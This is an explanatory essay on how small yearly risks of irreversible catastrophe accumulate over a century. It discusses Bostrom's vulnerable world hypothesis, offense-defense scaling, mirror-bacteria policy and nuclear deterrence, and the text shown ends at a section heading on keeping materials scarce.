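# Weighing small probabilities of irreversible technological catastrophe over a century

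## What does a small yearly risk amount to over a century?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For almost all of history, only natural events such as asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions could have caused one, and humans have lived with those dangers for hundreds of thousands of years. Since the middle of the twentieth century, technology has added new dangers, starting with nuclear weapons. Philosophers, economists and risk analysts have since tried to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is and how much is worth giving up to prevent it.

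Suppose the chance of an irreversible technological catastrophe is one in a thousand each year. In any single year, a person might notice nothing and a government could budget as though the danger did not exist. But the risk recurs every year, so it adds up to almost 8% over an eighty-year life and 9.5% over a century.

### What makes a loss final

Later writers still quote the definition of existential risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) gave in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second part includes cases where people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and it requires a judgement about which development is desirable. Others use narrower definitions. The economists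 Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, models every existential catastrophe as an extinction, partly to keep the mathematics manageable. Two estimates of "existential risk" may therefore measure different things.

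A total loss is an outcome that allows no recovery and no further chance to correct the mistake. The term is broader than existential catastrophe, which is a total loss for humanity. Death is a total loss for one person, and genocide can be one for a people. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover.

Humanity can recover from some enormous disasters. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. In the later paper, Bostrom added that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why the survivors would never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the failure to recover as a separate step between an AI-related disaster and an existential one, and they ask for separate evidence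 for it. People live in scattered places and in very different circumstances, so an argument that a disaster would be global does not show that it would reach everyone.

The yearly chance of existential catastrophe is the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster multiplied by the chance that survivors fail to recover from it. Suppose such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and survivors fail to recover from one in twenty. The yearly chance of existential catastrophe is then 1% × 5%, or 0.05%. Treating the 1% as the chance of existential catastrophe would overstate the risk by a factor of twenty. A rarer disaster, with a yearly chance of 0.1%, would pose a greater existential risk than this one if recovery from it were impossible.

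### From one year to a hundred

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance as seen from today that the catastrophe happens in the hundredth year is only 0.37%, because the world would first have to survive ninety-nine years. Cumulative risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens at least once in a stated period.

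The easiest way to compute cumulative risk is to start from survival. If the hazard rate is p, the world gets through one year with probability 1 − p. It gets through two years with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and through n years with probability (1 − p)^n. Whatever remains is the cumulative risk:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Yearly risk | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years | Yearly risk × 100 |
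|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 200% |

At low rates, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives a good estimate of the total risk. At higher rates it overstates it, because it counts dangers in years that the world may never reach. For the same reason, prevention reduces the century's risk by a smaller proportion when the yearly risk is high. Halving a yearly risk of 0.1% nearly halves the century's risk, from 9.5% to 4.9%, but halving a yearly risk of 1% only reduces it from 63% to 39%.

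The formula assumes the same rate every year. If the rate changes, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the chances of surviving each year. Writers who treat time as continuous add up the hazards, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which concerns the pace of AI development, uses the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and gives a probability of about 11%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call H the "cumulative risk", though it is not a probability and can exceed 1. A hazard of 1% a year for two centuries gives a cumulative risk of 2 and a probability of about 86%.

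The calculation can also be run backwards, from a target to the yearly hazard it permits. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), on settlements in space, uses a 99% chance of surviving a century as a design example, which allows a hazard of about 0.01% a year. The paper warns that a successful ten-year prototype cannot show that a settlement meets such a target. The chance of ten years without catastrophe is 99.9% at a hazard of 0.01% a year and still 90% at 1% a year, so a quiet decade is very weak evidence about which rate is correct. Over a century, the lower rate means a 1% risk of catastrophe and the higher rate a 63% risk.

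### When nobody knows the rate

The yearly rate of an event that has never happened is usually uncertain, and this uncertainty changes the cumulative risk. Suppose the evidence leaves an even chance that the hazard is zero or 2% a year. The risk over a century is then either zero or 87%, which averages to 43%. Putting the average yearly rate of 1% into the formula would overstate the risk at 63%.

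The difference arises because surviving for a time is evidence for the lower rate. In the first year both calculations give a risk of 1%. But a catastrophe can happen only in the world with a 2% hazard, so every year survived makes the safe world a little more probable. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the chance that the world is the dangerous one has fallen from 50% to 27%, and the risk for the following year has fallen from 1% to about 0.5%. After a hundred years the yearly risk is roughly 0.2%. Someone who applies a flat 1% throughout ignores this evidence. Over ten years this hardly matters, since the flat rate gives a total risk of 9.6% and the correct figure is 9.1%. Over five hundred years the flat rate makes catastrophe 99% likely, while the true figure can never rise above 50%, the chance that there was any danger to begin with.

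The philosopher Toby Ord works out a more general version in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. Ord assumes that the hazard rate is constant but unknown, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. The risk that a reasonable observer should assign to the next year then falls as time passes, and the chance of survival eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, far more slowly than under any known fixed rate. With a maximum of 2% a year, so that the average is again 1%, Ord's formula gives a risk over the century of about 57%.

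The estimated risk can fall even if the world has not become any safer. Ord compares this to watching an atom of a radioactive isotope whose half-life is unknown. The longer the atom goes without decaying, the longer one should expect it to last, even though the atom itself has not changed. If observers are certain that the rate exceeds some minimum, survival can lower their estimate towards that minimum but not below it.

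*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that demographers have long known the same pattern in populations. When a group contains both frail and robust members, the frail tend to die first, so the group's death rate falls even if no individual's risk has changed. A falling estimate of risk after some quiet decades therefore does not prove that anyone's precautions have worked.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk can also be a reason for more concern. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk is 0.01% a year but allows a 10% chance that it is 1%. The 0.01% rate alone implies a 1.0% risk over the century. Weighing both possibilities gives 7.2%, and nearly nine tenths of that comes from the less likely rate. Uncertainty about a constant rate lowers the cumulative risk compared with using the average rate, but it can raise it severalfold compared with using one's best guess.

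### Risks that last and risks run once

The risks discussed so far accumulate over time. They are state risks, which continue for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Asteroids are the usual example. If nobody can deflect them, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. A transition risk arises once, when people first develop or try a technology. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though others had mentioned it before.

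The first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, was a transition risk. Some people worried then that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people had to act on what they knew at the time. Probability in this sense is the degree of belief a reasonable person would hold given the available evidence. Bostrom points out that a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether there is a hungry lion inside, even if the cave turns out to be empty.

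The formula works for both sorts of risk, but n is the number of years for a state risk and the number of attempts for a transition risk. Ten separate experiments, each with a 1% chance of ending everything, carry a cumulative risk of 9.6% whether scientists perform them all within a year or spread them over a century. This assumes that nobody learns anything from the earlier experiments that would make the later ones safer. A single technology can bring both sorts of risk. The atomic test posed a transition risk that was over in seconds, and the arsenals that followed it have posed a state risk ever since.

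### Why a first error can be the last

Analysts commonly use expected value to compare a small chance of a great loss with the certain cost of preventing it. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes an example from medicine in which a liability claim costs $500,000 on average and the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation, which implies a 1% chance of a claim. A hospital that holds many thousands of consultations will pay about $5,000 in claims per consultation.

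The same calculation is harder to interpret for extinction. A 0.01% yearly chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 800,000 deaths a year, but in almost every year nobody would die from this cause, and in one year everybody might. Humanity could not recover from that loss in later years, as the hospital can after a bad year. Philosophers disagree about whether expected value should settle the choice when the probability is tiny.

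Irreversibility also takes away the usual way of making things safer. People have learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and reactor failures largely by suffering them, finding out what went wrong, and changing the design or the rules. Bostrom argues that this cannot work for existential risks, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. The precautions have to be in place before the first failure, so people must pay for them without having seen the harm they prevent. Until that failure, the record will contain no catastrophes, whatever the true rate.

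Other evidence can partly substitute for a record of past disasters. Small asteroid impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones occur. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors combine what they know about the failures of individual parts, and *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* proposes testing space habitats in a similar way, by deliberately causing faults in components and observing the effects. These methods require either a smaller version of the disaster or a mechanism that people understand well enough to analyze part by part. Bostrom thinks most of the gravest risks have no precedent.

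A century is a useful period over which to add up a yearly risk. A government with a four-year term, facing a yearly risk of 0.1%, sees a 0.4% risk before the next election and has more urgent problems. Over a hundred years, the same yearly risk adds up to nearly 10%. A century is also short enough that some of today's infants will live through most of it. Totals over much longer periods are less useful for decisions because, as Thorstad observes, people today may be able to reduce the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but have far less influence over what happens a thousand centuries from now.

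## Can a technology leave its targets with no defence?

A yearly risk lasts for a century only if nobody finds a way to remove it. People have survived dangerous inventions so far because they found protection against them, or because few people were able or willing to use them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if people had no protection against a dangerous invention and many were able and willing to use it.

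### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If Szilard had then kept quiet, other physicists would have had no reason to stop publishing, and if he had explained the danger, he would have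 spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would have wondered why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. The ingredients would have been too common to confiscate. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. Even the collapse of civilisation would not have ended the danger for good, because survivors would have remembered the method or their descendants would have rediscovered it.

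The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this story. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
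- No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Humanity could still recover from such an event, so a vulnerable world does not necessarily face an existential catastrophe. Bostrom sets the threshold this low because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic countermeasures, and he thinks people would accept some of them to prevent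 events much less severe than extinction. A probability given for the hypothesis is therefore not a probability of extinction.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis describes only what happens if policing and world governance stay roughly as weak as they are, so it does not imply that civilisation is doomed.

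### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of easy mass destruction, which Bostrom labels Type-1. The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same five people could make a biological agent in that time that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years under present conditions.

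A technology can also be dangerous in the hands of a few governments if it gives an advantage to whichever attacks first (Type-2a). By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, above all on submarines, so neither could expect to win by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and each side would have known that the other knew this too, so leaders with ordinary motives could have started a war out of fear.

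In another case (Type-2b), no one can do great harm alone, but a great many people each do a little. Bostrom's example is a version of global warming in which temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C. He also imagines an action that saves people a small part of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt that many people.

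The remaining possibility is a hidden accident (Type-0), in which the people in charge are well coordinated and mean no harm but wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into a different form of matter, which he considers extremely unlikely. The risk calculations that physicists made before early nuclear tests illustrate more realistically how such a mistake could happen.

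### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that N people or groups are capable of using a destructive technology, and each has a chance q of doing so. The formula for cumulative risk applies again, with actors in place of years, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

| Capable actors | Risk if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance | Risk if each has a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
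| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 99.995% |

More actors and more years multiply the risk of catastrophe. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If each had a 0.01% chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the risk over a century would be 8.6%. With a thousand such actors, catastrophe would be almost certain. To keep the century's risk at 1% when a million people have the means, each person's yearly chance of starting a catastrophe would have to be about one in ten billion, and no screening programme could show that anyone was that safe.

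Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If one person in a hundred had the necessary skill, and skill were unrelated to motive, about 80 people would have both. That is far too many if a single release of an agent kills billions. But 80 people with easy nukes might be too few to devastate civilisation, because each could probably destroy only a city or two. The formula gives the chance of at least one attack, which is the chance of catastrophe only if one attack is enough to cause it.

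Well-meaning actors can also cause a catastrophe. Bostrom and two colleagues have described a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when people share goals but judge the evidence differently. If any of them can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. Suppose twenty laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a disastrous experiment is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%.

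These figures assume that the actors decide independently, which is often false. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of attacking in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is 63%. Now suppose attacks happen only in crisis years, which are one year in ten, and each person then has a 1% chance of attacking. The average chance per person is unchanged, but the chance of at least one attack in any given year falls to 10%, because the attacks are concentrated in fewer years. This clustering lowers the risk of devastation if a single attack is enough to cause it, but if devastation takes five attacks in a year, clustering raises the yearly risk from 0.4% to 9.7%. Bostrom expects some clustering, since after one nuclear attack the idea would occur to everyone. A failed attempt could have the opposite effect by prompting governments to take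 precautions before anyone else tries.

The chance q can also change over time. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce many of its members. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite aliens to invade the Earth. A novel can suggest how people come to want such things, but it is not evidence of how often they do.

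Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of willing attackers would do much to prevent easy mass destruction. Nobody knows how powerful the technology would be, so he treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the old number was just enough to cause devastation and the new one is not. Halving covers a factor of two in a range that spans a factor of several thousand, or about 8% of the range on a logarithmic scale, which is consistent with Bostrom's own estimate of 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, even a tenfold reduction would help in only about a quarter of cases.

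### What "no defence" can mean

In the strongest sense, a technology leaves its targets with no defence if no defence is physically possible. This is very hard to establish, because it means ruling out every future defence as well as every existing one. Bostrom says only that it may be true of nuclear explosions.

A defence might also exist but cost too much. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when preventing unacceptable damage becomes reasonably affordable, which depends on what each side must pay. If an attack costs $1,000 and protection costs $10 for each of eight billion people, the defenders must spend $80 billion to block an attack that almost any adult in a rich country could afford. The world could pay that once, but not every week if attackers could design a new weapon that often. Costs can fall, however, so a defence that is unaffordable today may be routine in fifty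 years.

In other cases the defence comes too late. If a new weapon carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each month and a defence takes two years to develop and distribute, the total risk over those two years is about 21%. The danger continues after a remedy is discovered, because people must still manufacture it and get it to everyone who needs it, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Bostrom thinks the warning could be very short in some cases. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction.

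A defence can also work well and still leave gaps. If it stops 99% of attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attacks succeeds. A defence may protect only some targets, as when a vaccine protects people but not the animals and crops they depend on.

Only some of these failures last. A vulnerability is permanent if no later defence closes it and the knowledge behind the technology is never lost. A technology with no possible defence therefore creates a permanent vulnerability if that knowledge survives. A defence's delay or high cost may be temporary, but a defence that arrives after a total loss can't help.

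### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Whether a technology favours attack or defence can depend on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe a conflict with a function that gives the attacker's expected success for every combination of investments, and examine how that success changes when both investments rise together.

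One of their models concerns flaws in software. An attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender has not found it. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each searching at random. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can use 1.6 of them on average. If each finds five, the attacker can use 2.5. If each finds eight, the number falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but later helps the defender, because the defender has missed few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. Small armies leave gaps along a border where an attacker can concentrate its forces, while a large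 enough defending army covers the whole front.

They name four conditions that together produce this pattern. A full defence at any one point must stop an attack there, and with enough investment the defender must be able to fully defend every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Finally, the attack as a whole must succeed to some degree if it succeeds at even one point, and fail if it fails at all of them.

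Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target and the defender fires one at every incoming missile. On average, one missile gets through if the attacker fires ten, and a hundred get through if the attacker fires a thousand, even though the defender has also spent a hundred times as much. The defender cannot keep adding interceptors without limit, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect larger arsenals to keep favouring the attacker.

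If one successful attack could cause a total loss, even the favourable pattern offers limited comfort. In the software example, when both sides have found nine of the ten flaws, the attacker still has 0.9 usable flaws on average. The balance has been moving towards the defender for some time by then, but an attacker who needs only one usable flaw is still very likely to have one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions can be applied by treating each organism that a pathogen can infect as a point that needs defending. Governments could in principle protect everyone with an effective, inexpensive vaccine if the pathogen infected only humans, but no government could protect every organism at risk if it also infected wild animals and plants.

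### Mirror bacteria

Some biologists fear that a laboratory could one day create an organism of this second sort. Many of life's molecules have a "handedness": they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but scientists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

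In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) against making mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had considered mirror organisms a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. The scientists estimated that the ability to make them was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

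The scientists fear that the natural checks on bacteria would fail against mirror bacteria. *Mirror Life* (2026), by the research organisation RAND, explains that immune systems, predators and most medicines have adapted to, or work against, molecules of the normal handedness. A mirror bacterium could therefore infect humans, animals and plants while escaping whatever would normally kill it. RAND adds that once one such organism existed, knowledge of how to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly, and concludes that prevention is the only reliable defence. The scientists oppose making even mirror bacteria with engineered limits on their spread, according to UNIAN's *Дзеркальні бактерії можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, a Ukrainian news report on the warning.

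A defence may still be physically possible. RAND writes that most medicines depend on normal handedness, so some may not. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that mirror bacteria might outstrip society's ability to develop and deploy countermeasures at scale. The fear is therefore mainly that countermeasures would arrive too late or protect too little. Doctors might save a patient who reached hospital, but nobody could treat every forest, farm and wild animal on which people rely.

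The largest gap in the scientific case is that nobody has observed how a complete mirror organism behaves. The Straits Times acknowledges that such an organism would begin at a disadvantage because it could digest fewer of the nutrients available in nature. According to British scientific advisers cited by the news site kz24.news in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The article considers it too strong to claim that mirror bacteria would certainly destroy all life on Earth. Its account of the advice is second-hand, but the uncertainty is real. The warning makes a good case that the danger is plausible but does not establish how probable it is.

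Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that scientists are also divided over banning mirror-life research at this stage, and that no government has yet passed a law against it. The United States has gone furthest, with a federal policy dated 20 July 2026 that ends federal funding for several categories of dangerous biological research. The virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that a footnote extends this to the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Federal agencies had up to 120 days to issue detailed guidance, so some of it might not appear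 until November. The policy does not prohibit privately funded work, and Huxiu reports that controlling such work would require new legislation from Congress.

A funding ban in one country leaves many others who could try to create mirror life. On 31 July 2026, RAND researchers published a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating it. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) summarises the researchers' view that some scientists might try because they reject the warnings, believe they could control the risks, or want a biological weapon. Only the last reason requires bad intentions, so the unilateralist's curse is at least as relevant here as terrorism. The strategy calls for openness and early cooperation with other scientific powers, especially China, because the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work. An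 article in Think Global Health likewise argues that voluntary restraint by scientists is not enough.

It is harder to decide where the restrictions should begin. The scientists who issued the warning want work on useful mirror molecules to continue, but some of that work could bring a complete mirror organism closer. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, which describes a project to assess the technical steps towards mirror life, says there is no established way to identify which research needs restrictions. For now, the expected delay of a decade or more gives governments time to work this out, but that estimate is less certain than it seems because it depends on how fast neighbouring fields advance.

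### Does the urn mislead?

Ćirković argues that drawing balls at random is a poor model of how technology develops, because inventors build on earlier inventions and test and improve their designs step by step. Bostrom accepts much of this. He suggests imagining balls with different textures, which give some clue to their colour, and elastic bands that tie some of them together, so that one discovery brings others with it. The order of discovery also matters, since a weapon that would devastate a world without a defence may do far less harm in a world that already has one.

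These changes most weaken Bostrom's claim that if there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, people will eventually draw it. That follows if they draw blindly for long enough, but if they can recognise a dangerous ball by touch, they may be able to leave it alone. The vulnerable world hypothesis itself does not depend on blind chance, because people could see a dangerous technology coming for decades and still develop it if each government feared that a rival would do so first.

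Ćirković would go further and map the possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows the inventions a player needs before reaching the next one. He compares the task to repairing a car. Its thousands of parts might make a driver who knows nothing about engines despair, but a mechanic has a rough idea of what each group of parts does and where it is likely to fail. Ćirković answers the objection that such a map is too complicated to draw by listing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, including Orville Wright, who said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris.

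The example also supports his critics. If a pioneer of aviation could not foresee what aeroplanes would do, a committee drawing a map could easily miss a dangerous invention or put it in the wrong place. Scientists recognised the danger of mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone was likely to create one, which would have been impossible if invention were like drawing blindly from an urn. But they did so only after some of them had already made such organisms a goal. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay on the 2024 warning, says the threat can be avoided only if it is widely known. A detailed map could also show a malicious reader where to look, as Szilard's explanation would have done in Bostrom's story. The RAND project on mirror life lists minimising such hazards among its aims.

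Another objection is that people have often feared new weapons and overestimated what attackers could do with them. Before the First World War, European governments expected quick offensives and failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders. Governments have also dealt with new dangers once they understood them. Under the Montreal Protocol, they phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, more than eighty years ago.

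This record is good evidence that a frightening technology is not necessarily a black ball, and that people can find unforeseen remedies. But the remedies often depended on only a few actors having the technology. Cities have been protected from nuclear missiles mostly by the difficulty of making bomb material, treaties that limit who has it, and the fear of retaliation among governments that want to survive, not by any shield. Bostrom points out that, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or other private organisation has ever had a nuclear weapon, so eighty years of restraint by a handful of states is weak evidence about what would happen if thousands of people had one.

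## What stable arrangements are possible once such a technology exists?

If someone discovers a weapon that has no defence yet, the world could settle into one of five arrangements. Scientists may find a defence later. The holders of the weapon may deter one another from using it. Governments may keep the necessary materials or knowledge out of most people's hands. Police and international institutions may become strong enough to prevent every use. Or civilisation may collapse so far that nobody can make the weapon.

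A later defence or a collapse ends the vulnerability, but under the other three arrangements the weapon remains possible and someone has to prevent its use every year.

### How a vulnerability can close

A defence stays effective as long as people maintain it and attackers find no way round it, and neither is certain. Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980, and governments then stopped vaccinating the public. The vaccine still works, but most people born since then have no immunity, so protection against a deliberate release would depend on how quickly governments could distribute stockpiled doses. An attacker might also alter a germ so that an existing vaccine failed. Filtering indoor air would be harder to get round, because filters trap many kinds of airborne germ.

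A collapse of civilization removes a vulnerability if people lose the ability to make the weapon, but Bostrom points out that existing weapons could outlast the factories. Survivors who rebuilt could also make the weapon again, as in the "easy nukes" scenario. The vulnerability is therefore permanently removed only if civilization never recovers, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

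Bostrom thinks that deliberately stopping all technological progress would require something close to an end to invention everywhere, and that permanent stagnation would also be an existential catastrophe. He has no such objection to giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research.

### Containing a risk and ending it

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much the risk of total loss depends on whether vulnerabilities close. The world starts out safe, and dangerous capabilities appear at a rate of 2% a year, each opening a vulnerability. While a vulnerability is open, the hazard of total loss is 0.5% a year, and defences close it at a rate of 5% a year. The world is then safe until the next capability appears. Only one vulnerability can be open at a time.

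Let S be the probability that the world is safe after t years, and V the probability that it has survived but is vulnerable. They change as follows:

dS/dt = −0.02 S + 0.05 V

dV/dt = 0.02 S − 0.055 V

The probability of loss by then is 1 − S − V. The first dangerous capability takes 50 years on average to appear. Once it does, the chance of loss before a defence arrives is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or one in eleven.

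| What happens after a dangerous capability appears | Loss within 100 years | Loss within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever closes it | 24% | 99% |
| Nothing closes it, but containment cuts the hazard to 0.05% a year | 3% | 38% |
| Defences close it at 5% a year, and new capabilities keep appearing | 11% | 74% |
| Defences close it at 5% a year, and no other capability ever appears | 7% | 9% |

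Defences more than halve the risk of catastrophe over a century, but 74% of histories still end in catastrophe within a thousand years, because each new capability brings another one-in-eleven chance of it. Strong containment lowers the risk further over both periods, but some hazard always remains, and containment fails within ten thousand years in 99% of histories. The risk levels off, at 9%, only if the last vulnerability is eliminated and no new one appears.

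Containing a risk is therefore different from ending it. Containment can still greatly benefit everyone who lives in the meantime, and it gives scientists more time to find a defence. A century without disaster does not show that an arrangement could last for ever, because in the model 76% of histories survive the first hundred years even when nothing ever closes the vulnerability.

### Deterrence

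Deterrence works when anyone who attacks can expect unbearable retaliation. The victim's weapons must survive the first strike, the victim must be able to tell who attacked, and the attacker must care about surviving. Deterrence fails if any of these conditions isn't met, or if a false alarm convinces one side that an attack has begun.

During the Cold War, both superpowers relied heavily on submarines to keep some of their weapons safe. Bostrom explains that the alternatives had drawbacks. For a time the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack if there were enough of them, but so many missiles would also threaten the other side's forces. Even the submarines may have been less safe than most planners believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet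 who said that American forces once knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Better sensors and data analysis could make weapons harder to hide again, especially for countries with small arsenals.

Deterrence also depends on who controls the weapons. At one point during the August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev, the coup leaders held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. Scholars still disagree about how much luck it took to get through the Cold War without a nuclear exchange.

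The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2026 it had fallen to an estimated 12,187, of which 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI expects the total to start rising, because governments are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). In May 2025, during a short conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Fear of nuclear weapons may have helped to limit the fighting, though the weapons had not prevented it.

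Treaties can make deterrence less dangerous by reducing each side's fear of a surprise. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each to inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. It expired in February 2026. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, so both governments were relying largely on their own intelligence before the treaty expired. The United States wants China to join a new agreement, but China objects that its arsenal, which SIPRI puts at about 620 warheads, is much smaller.

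The leaders of all three countries still say that they want to avoid nuclear war. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. Such a statement is easy to make and gives none of them a way to check what the others are doing.

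Deterrence becomes harder to maintain as more actors acquire the weapon. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, any of which could come into conflict, and twenty would form 190. Deterrence fails against someone who wants to die, or who can release a disease without anyone learning where it came from.

### Keeping materials and knowledge scarce

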